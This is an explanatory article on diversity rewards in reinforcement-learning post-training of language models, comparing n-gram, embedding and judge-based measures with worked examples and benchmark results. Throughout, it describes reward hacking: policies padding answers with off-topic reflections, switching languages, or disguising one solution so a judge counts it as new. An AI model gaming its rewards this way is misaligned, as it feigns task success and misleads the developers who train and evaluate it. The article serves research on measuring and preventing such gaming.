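# Can embedding distances and AI judges reward diversity without being gamed?

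## How a language model is rewarded for variety, and how the reward can be gamed

A diversity reward is the part of a language model's training signal that increases the more an answer differs from other answers to the same prompt. Developers add one because ordinary reinforcement learning tends to make a model repeat itself. They have to measure difference with a number, and training reinforces whatever raises that number. Often the easiest way to raise it is to reword the same answer.

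A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so it can give many different answers to the same prompt. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more probable. The model being trained is the *policy*, and each answer sampled from it is a *rollout*. For mathematics and code, the score is usually an *outcome reward*, which is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. Stories and travel advice can't be checked this way, so a *reward model*, a second network trained to rate the quality of whole responses, scores them instead.

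### Why training narrows the answers

If a problem has six correct solutions, a policy that always writes the same one earns the full outcome reward, and so does a policy that spreads its answers over all six. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that the training objective has the same value for every policy that is always right, so it doesn't favour the varied ones.

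A flat reward would only allow a policy to become narrow, but sampling pushes it in that direction. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a feedback loop in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses automatic checks. The policy learns only from solutions it produces, so a solution with a small early lead turns up more often, receives more reinforcement, and then turns up even more often. The loop is hard to reverse because as a solution becomes rare, its chance of appearing among the rollouts approaches zero, and so does its expected effect on the policy.

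Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the model it started as. Dymetman shows that as the penalty's weight shrinks towards zero, the ideal policy becomes the original model restricted to its correct answers, with their relative frequencies intact. That would preserve variety among correct answers, but a real network usually can't represent this distribution exactly, so training has to approximate it, and the approximation can be much less varied. In Dymetman's toy case, three of five answers are correct. One candidate policy is right 93% of the time and keeps the original proportions among the correct answers. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer in 88% of cases. Once the penalty is weak enough, the second policy scores higher on the training objective.

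Training for correctness narrows a model's answers when one answer is more likely to be right than another. *UpSkill* (2026) gives the example of a model that assigns Yes a 70% chance of being correct and No a 30% chance. Training pushes it towards answering Yes every time, since that is the best single guess.

d'Aliberti and colleagues measured the effect with ModeBench, a set of tasks such as graph colouring in which a program checks each answer and identifies which of the possible solutions it is, so wording doesn't affect the result. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with three algorithms in five domains. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, two correct answers to the same problem became less likely to differ. In the Python domain, the untrained model solved 73 of 128 test problems in more than one way. After training, that number fell to as few as 22, depending on the algorithm. Large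 commercial models also show little variety, although tests on finished models cannot show which stage of training is responsible. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was correct every time, but it produced an average of only 1.16 distinct colourings per problem.

Models also lose variety on open-ended tasks. In *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) asked a model to recommend a city for travel. Training on quality alone made it converge on one city. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) reports that diversity of both meaning and style fell steadily during training.

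Users of reasoning models often sample many answers and then vote among them or pick the best, which is pointless if the attempts are identical. The usual measure is *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. According to *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), training with verifiable rewards raises accuracy on a single attempt but sharply reduces the gain from further attempts. In *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested the value of variety by fixing the number of solutions and changing only how many methods they covered. With a majority vote over 16 solutions from a 3-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 58.1% when all 16 used the same method and 64.9% when they covered four. Variety also matters during training, because a model that keeps trying one method will not discover a better one.

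### One training step

Most of the methods at issue build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores a policy's answers against one another. In one step, the policy answers a prompt several times, often eight. These rollouts form a *group*. A checker or reward model gives each rollout a reward, and the algorithm subtracts the group's mean:

advantage of a rollout = its reward − mean reward of its group

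The update then makes rollouts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If four rollouts earn 1, 1, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.5, and the advantages are +0.5, +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. The original algorithm also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which would turn these into +1, +1, −1 and −1. Some later versions omit the division because it inflates tiny differences when rewards are noisy.

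If all four rollouts are correct, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. With a diversity reward, the developer also scores each rollout for diversity and adds that score to the quality reward or multiplies the two, so correct answers no longer all get the same reward.

The diversity score has to differ between rollouts. *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a bonus given equally to the whole group vanishes when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward, however varied the group is. The usual remedy is to score each rollout by its average distance from the others.

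Even then, subtracting the group's mean reward removes part of the bonus. A rollout far from its groupmates raises their scores as well as its own, which raises the mean subtracted from its reward. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much of the bonus remains. For a group of size G, a bonus based on pairwise distances has (G − 2) / (2(G − 1)) of the weight it would have if the update followed the group's average reward. That fraction is zero for a group of two, a third for a group of four and three sevenths for a group of eight. The pressure towards variety is therefore weaker than the reward formula suggests, at least in plain GRPO.

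### What counts as a difference, and three ways to score it

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, illustrate the difficulty with the equation x² − 5x + 6 = 0. Two students might both apply the quadratic formula, one writing out every intermediate step and the other simplifying at once. Their pages look different, but they use the same method. A third student who factors the left side into (x − 2)(x − 3) uses a different method.

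Differences of the first kind are *surface variation*, meaning changes in wording, notation, layout, language or style that leave the content unchanged. In mathematics, the most important difference in content is in the *approach*, the underlying strategy an answer uses to solve the problem. Lee and colleagues count two correct solutions as different approaches if they differ meaningfully in their mathematical tools, in how they set up the problem, or in their viewpoint, such as coordinates versus classical geometry. What counts as surface variation depends on the task. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) rewards variety in genre, style, tone and named characters, so a change of style that would be surface variation in a proof counts toward diversity in a story.

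Developers score difference in three main ways. An *n-gram measure* works on short sequences of n consecutive words. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, tested this one:

score = distinct n-grams that occur only in this rollout / all n-grams in this rollout

A rollout scores 0 if all of its sequences also occur elsewhere in the group, and 1 if none do. The formula does not depend on what the words mean.

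Embedding measures try to supply the meaning. An *embedding* is a vector, a long list of numbers, that a trained encoder assigns to a text, with the aim of placing similar meanings close together. The *cosine distance* between two texts is one minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 when the vectors point the same way. Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Creative Priming*, give the standard form of the reward:

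score = sum of cosine distances to the other rollouts / (G − 1)

This is simply the rollout's average distance from its groupmates.

The remaining family hands the decision to a *judge*, which is either a general language model or a classifier trained for the purpose. The judge sorts the group into clusters of answers with the same content, and small clusters earn more. DARLING, the method of Li and colleagues, uses a trained classifier and this score:

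score = (G − size of the rollout's cluster) / (G − 1)

An answer alone in its cluster scores 1, and if all the answers in a group match, each scores 0. Lee and colleagues instead tried rewarding each answer in a cluster of n with 1/n and with 1/√n. Hu and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward to get each answer's advantage, then multiply the advantage by a weight that shrinks as the cluster grows. When every answer in a group is correct, the advantages are all zero before and after weighting, so the group still provides no training signal.

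### The same four answers under each measure

Suppose the policy has produced four answers to Hu and colleagues' equation, all correct. The answers are invented for illustration.

- The plain answer: "Factor the equation into (x−2)(x−3)=0, so x is 2 or 3."
- The reworded copy: "Splitting the left side gives (x−2)(x−3)=0, hence the roots are 2 and 3."
- The new method: "The quadratic formula gives x=(5±1)/2, so x is 2 or 3."
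- The padded answer: the plain answer word for word, then a new paragraph, "Quadratic equations also describe the path of a thrown ball."

A teacher who wanted variety would reward only the new method. The n-gram measure here compares pairs of neighbouring words, counting each formula as one word and ignoring capitals, punctuation and paragraph breaks. All ten pairs in the plain answer also appear in the padded one, so the plain answer scores 0. The reworded copy has twelve pairs and shares none of them. Only five of the new method's ten pairs are unique to it, because it ends with the same phrase as the plain answer. The padded answer has twenty pairs, and ten are unique to it.

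The cosine distances here are made up, since real ones depend on the encoder. Suppose the plain answer is 0.04 from the reworded copy and 0.12 from the new method, and those two are 0.14 apart. Suppose also that the sentence about the ball moves the padded answer further away, to 0.26 from the plain answer, 0.27 from the reworded copy and 0.31 from the new method. The judge correctly puts the three factoring answers in one cluster and the quadratic formula in another.

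All four outcome rewards are 1, so after multiplying by the diversity score, each reward equals that score. The table gives the score and, in brackets, the advantage after GRPO subtracts the group mean.

| Answer | Word pairs found nowhere else | Mean cosine distance (illustrative) | Judge that sorts correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 0.00 (−0.50) | 0.14 (−0.05) | 0.33 (−0.17) |
| Reworded copy | 1.00 (+0.50) | 0.15 (−0.04) | 0.33 (−0.17) |
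| New method | 0.50 (0.00) | 0.19 (0.00) | 1.00 (+0.50) |
| Padded answer | 0.50 (0.00) | 0.28 (+0.09) | 0.33 (−0.17) |

Counting word pairs wrongly ranks the reworded copy first, and the new method gets no reinforcement. Padding also raises the score. Another ten words of new filler would bring the padded answer to 20 new pairs out of 30, a score of 0.67, and rank it above the new method.

The embedding measure handles the rewording much better, scoring the copy barely higher than the original. But it gives the padded answer the top score, because the encoder turns the whole text into one vector, and in this example a change of subject moves that vector further than a change of method does. This is *topic drift*, which means gaining measured distance by adding or switching to irrelevant content. Other encoders might well put the new method first, so the table shows that this outcome is possible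 but not how often it occurs.

Only the judge's scores match the teacher's verdict, because the example assumed that the judge sorted the answers correctly. Suppose instead that it mistakes the remark about the ball for a new idea and gives the padded answer its own cluster. Treating two answers with the same content as different is a *false split*. The padded answer and the new method then both score 1, the plain answer and the reworded copy each score 0.67, and GRPO reinforces the irrelevant sentence as strongly as the quadratic formula.

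### Measuring is one test, optimizing another

Two separate questions arise about any such measure, and a good answer to one can easily pass for a good answer to the other.

One question is whether the measure ranks ordinary answers correctly. To test this, a researcher collects answers from models that never trained on the measure, asks people which pairs differ in content, and compares their judgments with the measure's scores. The other question is whether the measure still ranks answers correctly after a policy has trained to raise it. Success on ordinary answers does not settle this, because training changes the answers the policy produces. For example, few ordinary solutions to a quadratic equation end with a remark about thrown balls, so a measure that rewards such remarks too highly could still do very well on the first test.

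Training can still reinforce off-topic responses that the measure rewards too highly. If one rollout in an early group wanders off topic and scores above the mean, GRPO makes wandering slightly more probable. More rollouts then wander, and they keep receiving the bonus as long as they differ from one another. Much the same loop made the policy narrow in the first place, but now it reinforces behavior that exploits a flaw in the measure. Raising the reward without achieving what the developer wanted from it is called *reward hacking*.

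When Li and colleagues rewarded new four-word sequences (4-grams) in mathematics training, the policy often gamed the reward by writing in a different language or adding reflections on how hard the problem was. These tricks are unrelated to solving the problem, and they would be too rare in ordinary solutions to worry someone who had tested the measure only on those. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* treats standard measures of both wording and meaning as open to reward hacking, so it uses them only to evaluate the finished model, not in the reward.

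A measure with known errors may still be a usable reward if the policy can't easily find answers that trigger them. In training, the average error matters less than whether some easy change to an answer reliably produces a large error.

Researchers disagree about why diversity rewards can be gamed. One position, represented by Li and colleagues' work, is that n-gram rewards fail because they count words, and that measuring meaning fixes the problem. A second position is that a model trained on a new measure stops exploiting wording and starts exploiting whatever that measure gets wrong. The main support for this comes from Lee and colleagues, who trained a policy against a language-model judge. A third position is that the problem lies in how developers combine the rewards. Its supporters can cite Chen and colleagues, who scored even mathematics with a reward model because they had observed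 reward hacking when only the final answer counted.

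## The case for rewarding meaning instead of wording

Supporters of semantic measures argue that if the reward counts only differences a reader would care about, rewording won't increase it. Li and colleagues built DARLING on this idea. They also trained policies with an n-gram reward in place of their classifier, which allows a direct comparison of the two.

### Teaching a classifier what counts as different

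DARLING's human labels come from *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,100 prompts that each have many good answers. It counts two answers as different if a user who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. So do five replies *NoveltyBench* prints from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to a question about the best car to buy in 2023. All five recommend the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid, each in different words. An n-gram measure would rate these replies as highly varied, even though they give a car buyer the same recommendation.

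Zhang and colleagues used this test to label 1,100 pairs of answers by hand, then fine-tuned a small language model to predict the labels. They also tried BLEU and ROUGE, which count shared word sequences, and BERTScore, which compares embeddings of individual words. All three diverged from the human labels, and the fine-tuned model did best. These results favor learning from human labels and give no particular support to off-the-shelf embeddings.

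Li and colleagues reused the labels but trained a new classifier that accepts up to 8,192 tokens, because the original accepted only 512. On 100 held-out pairs, the new classifier matched the human label 78% of the time, about as often as the original (79%). It did better than GPT-4o and o1-mini, two general-purpose OpenAI models that they prompted to make the same decision. With only 100 pairs, the standard error is about four percentage points.

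Training results matter more than accuracy in judging whether a classifier that gets one pair in five wrong is a safe reward. Accuracy doesn't measure whether a policy will find an easy edit that reliably makes the classifier label two responses with the same meaning as different.

### Four jokes about programming

Li and colleagues illustrate the score with four answers to a request for a short joke about programming. Two of the jokes play on the double meaning of "bug", and the classifier treats them as equivalent. Each bug joke therefore differs from two of the other three answers and scores 2/3. The remaining two jokes each differ from all three other answers and score 1.

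DARLING then multiplies this score by the quality reward. Suppose a reward model gives both bug jokes and the third joke 0.6 for quality, but gives the fourth, which makes no sense, 0.2. The products are 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.2. Their mean is 0.4, so the advantages are 0, 0, +0.2 and −0.2. Training reinforces the good, distinct joke and discourages the nonsensical one, although both have the highest possible diversity score.

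If the policy reworded one of the bug jokes from start to finish, DARLING would give it no extra reward unless the rewording changed the classifier's verdict. Because the verdict is yes or no, the policy can't earn partial credit by changing a few words at a time.

### Against a 4-gram reward on open-ended prompts

For the open-ended comparison, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real users, with a reward model scoring quality. They then replaced the classifier's score with the 4-gram score and again multiplied it by the quality score.

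The table shows how many distinct answers NoveltyBench counts among ten samples, along with two measures of quality, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard. Both use GPT-4o to compare a model's answers with those of a reference model. The AlpacaEval figure corrects for answer length.

| Training | Distinct answers out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate (%) | Arena-Hard creative writing win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
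| None (starting model) | 5.28 | 31.9 | 7.1 |
| GRPO, quality only | 2.08 | 48.7 | 61.1 |
| Quality × 4-gram score | 3.59 | 53.8 | 71.9 |
| DARLING | 5.49 | 55.2 | 68.8 |

Training on quality alone removed more than half of the starting model's distinct answers. A reward for unusual 4-grams recovered slightly less than half of that loss, while DARLING, which rewards varied content, recovered all of it and a little more. DARLING's reward also produced varied wording, with 96.0% of 4-grams distinct, compared with 95.6% under the 4-gram reward.

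The method also worked on a 70-billion-parameter model, although Li and colleagues report no 4-gram run at that size. Distinct answers fell from 2.95 to 2.31 with GRPO and rose to 4.26 with DARLING. In one prompt, the user asked for a single website to check first for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The starting model's four answers were all "Amazon". After DARLING, they were Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with a few sentences of justification, although the user had asked for none. Li and colleagues consider the two Bellroy answers meaningfully distinct because the justifications differ, but someone who wanted only a name would probably disagree.

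Part of DARLING's lead comes from a change to the algorithm. The GRPO run in the table includes the division by the group's standard deviation, and the other two runs omit it. When Li and colleagues kept the division in all three, the counts were 2.08 for GRPO, 2.79 for the 4-gram reward and 3.35 for the classifier. The order stayed the same, but the classifier's lead over the 4-gram reward shrank from 1.90 answers to 0.56. Much of the improvement in quality also comes from omitting the division, since plain GRPO without it reached 52.6% on AlpacaEval and 68.1% on Arena-Hard's creative prompts.

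The 4-gram reward matched DARLING on judged quality, scoring slightly lower on AlpacaEval and slightly higher in creative writing, where the margins of error are about three points either way. GPT-4o's verdicts therefore provide no evidence that gaming the 4-gram reward made the answers worse. DARLING's advantage on open-ended prompts depends on the count of distinct answers, which NoveltyBench produces with a classifier trained on the same human labels as DARLING's classifier.

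### Competition mathematics, where a program checks the answer

Mathematics is a more independent test. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, so the diversity classifier doesn't affect the score.

Li and colleagues needed a new classifier for mathematics because the human labels covered only open-ended prompts. They collected solutions from eight models, had Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct label whether pairs used the same strategy or different ones, and trained a smaller model to reproduce the labels. The smaller model agreed with Llama on 89% of 200 held-out examples. Lee and colleagues criticize this and similar work for not validating a judge's decisions against human ones.

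Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 10,000 problems. They then tested it on four sets of competition problems, sampling 256 answers to each problem. The first two columns of figures show averages across the four sets, and the last shows results for OlympiadBench alone.

| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@128 (%) | OlympiadBench pass@128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.32 | 50.17 | 71.11 |
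| GRPO, correctness only | 23.40 | 53.42 | 70.37 |
| Correctness × 4-gram score | 22.49 | 54.46 | 67.47 |
| DARLING | 26.91 | 61.04 | 74.41 |

Compared with plain GRPO, the 4-gram reward slightly lowered the success rate of a single attempt and raised pass@128 by only one point. DARLING improved both, by 3.5 and 7.6 points respectively. Dividing by the standard deviation can't explain the difference here, because removing it from plain GRPO barely changed the mathematics results.

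Three of the four sets have 30 problems each, so solving one more problem raises a set's score by more than three points. OlympiadBench has 675, so it deserves more weight than the simple average gives it. On OlympiadBench, the 4-gram policy scored below both plain GRPO and the starting model at pass@128, while DARLING scored above both. DARLING also raised average pass@128 for a 14-billion-parameter model, from 60.0% to 70.2%.

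Rewarding variety improves the first attempt. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because rollouts that follow several plans are more likely to include one that works, which training can then reinforce. Differences in wording alone don't improve those odds.

The 4-gram policy produced a lot of such text, including switches between languages and comments on difficulty. In the example Li and colleagues print, the solution reaches its boxed answer, 8, and then continues under a series of new headings. The added text covers which part felt "fuzzy", what the exercise taught, what similar problems might come up and how hard this one was. It also mentions a possible version in four dimensions.

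Because this trick comes after the answer, the checker still finds the 8 and the outcome reward stays at 1. Two rambling afterthoughts rarely share many four-word sequences, so they raise the n-gram score. Like the padding in the quadratic example, they add no mathematics, so a classifier that compares strategies should ignore them.

The pass rates show that DARLING's reward produced something useful for solving problems, which the 4-gram reward mostly failed to do. DARLING's policy may still have padded its responses, since the checker ignores text after the answer in its case too.

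### Paying for rare strategies

In *Rewarding the Rare*, Hu and colleagues argue that even meaning is too loose a target. They object to both embedding distance and word-level measures because either may count two presentations of the quadratic formula as diverse. Their reward depends only on the strategy used.

Li and colleagues ruled out a general language model as the judge because it would slow training too much. Hu and colleagues use one and accept the slower training. Their judge is a larger model from the same family as the policy, for example a 72-billion-parameter judge for a 7-billion-parameter policy. It receives all eight rollouts for a problem together and sorts them by strategy. Hu and colleagues instruct it to separate solutions only when their overall strategies are completely distinct. In physics, using conservation of energy instead of Newton's second law counts as a different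 strategy, but using different coordinates does not.

This is a stricter standard than the one used for DARLING's mathematics labels. Li and colleagues told Llama to mark two solutions as different if they differed meaningfully in crucial intermediate steps, even if they shared a general approach. Two judges given these different standards could both follow their instructions perfectly and still sort the same group differently.

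The weight that Hu and colleagues apply to each rollout's advantage is:

weight = 1 / (size of the rollout's cluster)^α

The setting α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is ordinary GRPO, and larger values penalize common strategies more. If half of the eight rollouts are correct, the advantages are +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. With α = 1, a correct answer that is alone in its cluster keeps its full +1, while a correct answer in a cluster of four gets +0.25. A wrong answer alone in its cluster keeps its full −1, so wrong solutions gain nothing from being unusual. Since the weight never exceeds 1, no correct answer can get a larger advantage than it would under ordinary GRPO.

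The results favor this reward over training for correctness alone. Hu and colleagues report AUC@64, which is roughly the average of pass@k for k from 1 to 64. On problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 0.131 before training, 0.116 after GRPO and 0.160 with the rarity weight. For Qwen3-8B on the mathematics questions of Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark, the scores were 0.200, 0.190 and 0.217. The best competing method, which concentrates training on the tokens where the model is least certain, scored 0.205. The advantage sometimes fades with more attempts. On the same exam, Qwen2.5 trained with the rarity weight averaged 0.291 over up to 256 attempts, the same as before training.

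Hu and colleagues also checked the strategies without relying on the judge's clusters. They collected published human solutions to 20 hard AIME problems and merged those that shared a core idea. Then they counted how many of these ideas appeared among the correct answers in 32 attempts. The trained model covered more ideas than the untrained one on four problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five known ideas, while the untrained model found two. On a counting problem, it found three of the four, while the untrained model found one.

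That is encouraging, but the sample is small and the only comparison is with the untrained model. Because only correct answers count, a model that solves a problem more often has more chances to show different ideas, whatever its reward. Hu and colleagues also didn't train a policy with an n-gram or embedding reward. Their experiments support rewarding judged strategies over rewarding correctness alone, but they can't show that a judge is harder to game than a word count.

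### Three measures inside one method

Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) compare all three kinds of measure in *Hint-Guided Diversified Policy Optimization for LLM Reasoning*. Their method, HDPO, measures variety within a single rollout. The policy first proposes up to five possible solutions, each outlined in a few sentences without detailed calculations, then selects one and works through it. Before reinforcement learning begins, the policy learns this format from about 83,000 examples written by a larger model.

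The diversity reward is the average cosine distance between the outlines' embeddings, and a rollout receives it only if its final answer is correct. Its weight is zero for the first 20 of 200 training steps and then gradually rises to 0.5. A separate reward encourages the policy to select an outline it generated with high confidence.

Cao and colleagues then changed how they measured similarity. In the lexical version, they add the BLEU and ROUGE scores of each pair of outlines. In the judge version, they ask a 4-billion-parameter language model whether two outlines are the same and use the probability of "Yes" as their similarity. The scores below are pass@3 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, and the averages are calculated here from the four scores.

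| Diversity measure | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | GPQA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No diversity reward | 27.24 | 90.20 | 60.16 | 66.29 | 60.97 |
| Shared words (BLEU + ROUGE) | 29.76 | 92.01 | 62.81 | 67.76 | 63.09 |
| Embedding, bge-m3 | 31.24 | 92.73 | 64.48 | 69.31 | 64.44 |
| Embedding, Qwen3 0.6B | 31.69 | 93.28 | 64.76 | 69.89 | 64.91 |
| Embedding, Qwen3 4B | 32.12 | 93.85 | 65.54 | 70.26 | 65.44 |
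| Language-model judge | 32.51 | 92.14 | 64.22 | 70.47 | 64.84 |

Every semantic version beat the lexical one on every benchmark. Some leads are tiny, such as the judge's 0.13 points on MATH-500, and Cao and colleagues give no error margins for these scores. Still, the result held for all three encoders and the judge, and the larger Qwen3 encoder did better than the smaller one. The judge did no better on average than the embeddings and took more computation, so HDPO uses the smaller Qwen3 encoder by default.

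Together with DARLING's mathematics results, this is the strongest evidence for rewarding meaning. In both comparisons, semantic rewards beat n-gram rewards on a score separate from the diversity measure. Merely learning to fool the classifier or the encoder would not obviously have helped a policy solve more problems.

The lexical reward still raised the average by 2.1 points, compared with 3.5 to 4.5 for the semantic versions. HDPO may have protected it, because its short outlines leave little room for musing and wrong answers earn no diversity reward. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also limited the diversity reward to correct answers. They rewarded low word overlap and unusual equations, and their method, DIVER, beat plain GRPO on both first and repeated attempts. Semantic rewards need such precautions too. When Cao and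 colleagues raised the final weight of their embedding reward from 0.5 to 0.7, training became unstable, and they report that the policy optimized for diversity at the expense of correctness.

Switching from a wording-based reward to an embedding-based one doesn't guarantee a better policy. Lee and colleagues compared DQO, the embedding-based method of Chen and colleagues, with the version of DIVER that rewards only differences in wording. On a 7-billion-parameter model, DQO reached 31.9% at pass@1 and 66.2% at pass@32, while DIVER reached 38.4% and 72.2%. Plain GRPO, which has no diversity reward, also beat DQO, with 37.1% and 71.7%. The order was the same on a 3-billion-parameter model, with smaller gaps. DQO and DIVER differ in more than their diversity measures, so embeddings may not be the reason DQO did worse.

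## The case that optimization moves the exploit

Lee and colleagues ran that comparison and found that policies trained for diversity used fewer approaches than the untrained model, even when a judge of approaches supplied the reward. One general reason to expect this is that training reinforces whatever earns more than the group's average, and a rollout can earn more through a measurement error as well as through a new approach. If the error is easier to trigger, training will mostly reinforce the error. Replacing a word count with an encoder or a judge changes which errors are available, but training still finds them by the same process.

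### Why a disguise can pay better than a new method

One reward that Lee and colleagues tested gives each correct rollout in a cluster of n a diversity bonus of 1/√n. If eight correct rollouts all use the same approach, each earns 1/√8, or about 0.35. A correct rollout that the judge places in a cluster by itself earns 1.

The policy can earn the bonus of 1 by solving the problem in a new way, or by disguising the old solution with new notation and headings until the judge wrongly counts it as different. In an invented example, the disguised copy is still correct 90% of the time, while the unfamiliar method is correct only 30% of the time. Only correct answers earn the bonus, so if the judge counts the disguised copy as different, its average bonus is 0.9, three times the new method's 0.3.

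Even with a perfect judge, the new method would earn less reward here. If a correct answer also earns an outcome reward of 1, a plain copy that is right 90% of the time averages 0.9 × 1.35, or about 1.22, while the new method, right 30% of the time, averages 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. The new method would have to succeed about 61% of the time to match the copy.

With other numbers, real variety earns more. If the new method works 80% of the time and the disguise fools the judge only one time in five, the new method earns 1.6 in total and the disguise about 1.33. So by this argument, we should expect a policy to game a diversity reward only where new methods are hard to carry out and false splits are easy to cause.

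Lee and colleagues filtered the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set, a standard collection of competition problems, for those with at least three distinct approaches that a 4-billion-parameter model could carry out. Only 2,469 passed, though the filter also removed very easy and very hard problems. On many of the rest, a policy may have little real variety to offer.

They also fine-tuned one copy of Qwen3-4B on responses that solve a problem using three different approaches, and another on responses that present one approach in three formats. The first copy was 11.7 percentage points more accurate than the second on problems where the model could carry out the alternative approaches. On 30 problems where it could not, the difference was 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error.

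### How one false split spreads

When all eight rollouts are correct, the diversity bonus supplies the whole training signal. If the judge classes one disguised copy as different from the other seven, that copy gets 1 and the others each get 1/√7, or 0.38. After GRPO subtracts the mean, the advantages are +0.54 and −0.08. Hu and colleagues' DIVER also divides by the group's standard deviation, which turns these into +2.65 and −0.38. The division cancels the weight on the bonus, so in such a group a developer can't weaken this signal by making the bonus smaller.

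A correct rollout with a truly new method would be reinforced just as strongly, but the two kinds occur at different rates among the correct rollouts.

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe this kind of selection with an equation from evolutionary biology. For any trait visible in the text of an answer, one training update has this effect:

change in the trait's average level = covariance between the trait and the factor by which the update multiplies an answer's probability

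A trait can spread without being part of the reward. Soubki and colleagues built a toy policy with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and rewarded only quality. A trait that correlated with quality became more common, and one that correlated negatively with it became less common. The equation also closely tracked how a small language model's tendency to follow wrong hints changed during GRPO training on arithmetic, where the reward depended only on correctness.

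Disguise would spread in the same way if the judge treats disguised copies as distinct answers more often than plain ones. But a trait cannot spread if no answer shows it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) therefore predicts which flaw a policy will exploit first from how often the policy produces each flaw and how often the judge accepts it.

A policy could sometimes fake diversity by changing a single word. In *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), the policy writes programs for optimization problems and declares its strategy in a tag at the start, and correct programs with rarer strategies get a bonus. Changing the tag would be the easiest way to get it, so the designers check the declared strategy against the rest of the response before giving the bonus.

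The training record can't be used to identify which splits are false. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove the equivalent result for checkers that accept some wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts 50% of responses and a tenth of those are wrong, so 45% of all responses are accepted and right. If the checker later accepts 60% and three tenths of those are wrong, the reward has risen but the share of all responses that are accepted and right has fallen to 42%. The prompts, responses and verdicts would look the same if every accepted answer were right, so no monitor that relies on them alone can distinguish this decline from a real improvement.

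The proof is about correctness, but its reasoning also applies to a diversity judge. A developer needs outside information, such as human labels or a held-out judge, to find out whether the judge's splits reflect real differences.

### What existing diversity rewards did to the number of approaches

Lee and colleagues used a held-out judge. They trained the Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B base models on the MATH training set for 100 steps, with eight rollouts per problem. Besides plain GRPO, they tested the embedding-based DQO and two forms of DIVER, one that rewards only low word overlap (DIVER-TD) and one that rewards only unusual equations (DIVER-ED).

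To count approaches, they sampled 64 solutions per problem from each policy and had GPT-5.2, a judge they had checked against human labels, cluster the correct ones. They then calculated approach coverage, or cov@16, the expected number of distinct approaches among 16 correct solutions:

cov@16 = sum, over all clusters, of the chance that 16 randomly chosen correct solutions include at least one from that cluster

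For example, if 60 of 64 correct solutions use one approach and four use another, a draw of 16 always includes the first approach and includes the second 69% of the time. Coverage is then 1.69. Because the number of correct solutions is fixed, a policy can't raise its coverage just by being right more often.

The first two columns of figures come from the main runs. The third comes from 3B policies that Lee and colleagues retrained with three random seeds. The last comes from their use of Claude Sonnet 5, an Anthropic model, to judge the 3B policies from the main runs.

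| Training | 3B, GPT-5.2 | 7B, GPT-5.2 | 3B, three seeds (mean ± standard deviation) | 3B, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 2.302 | 1.956 | – | 2.129 |
| GRPO | 1.786 | 1.761 | 1.707 ± 0.091 | 1.791 |
| DQO (embeddings) | 1.853 | 1.508 | 1.690 ± 0.141 | 1.766 |
| DIVER-TD (word overlap) | 1.519 | 1.524 | 1.613 ± 0.088 | 1.756 |
| DIVER-ED (equations) | 1.884 | 1.573 | 1.753 ± 0.124 | 1.712 |

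Every trained policy covered fewer approaches than its starting model, with either judge and across seeds. This narrowing isn't an artifact of language-model judges, because d'Aliberti and colleagues also found it with a program that identifies each solution exactly. But plain GRPO caused narrowing too, so narrowing alone doesn't show that the policies gamed anything, and it is more useful to compare them with GRPO than with their starting models.

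DQO did slightly better than GRPO on the 3B model, but the lead disappears when Lee and colleagues average over seeds. On the 7B model, all three diversity rewards fell below GRPO, by 0.19 to 0.25, and DQO had the lowest coverage of all. However, Lee and colleagues repeated runs only on the 3B model.

Longer training didn't restore the lost approaches. After 200 steps, coverage for the 3B models was 1.450 with GRPO, 1.453 with DIVER-TD and 1.587 with DQO. DQO kept somewhat more variety but had learned less, solving 25.9% of OlympiadBench problems on the first attempt, compared with 31.4% for GRPO.

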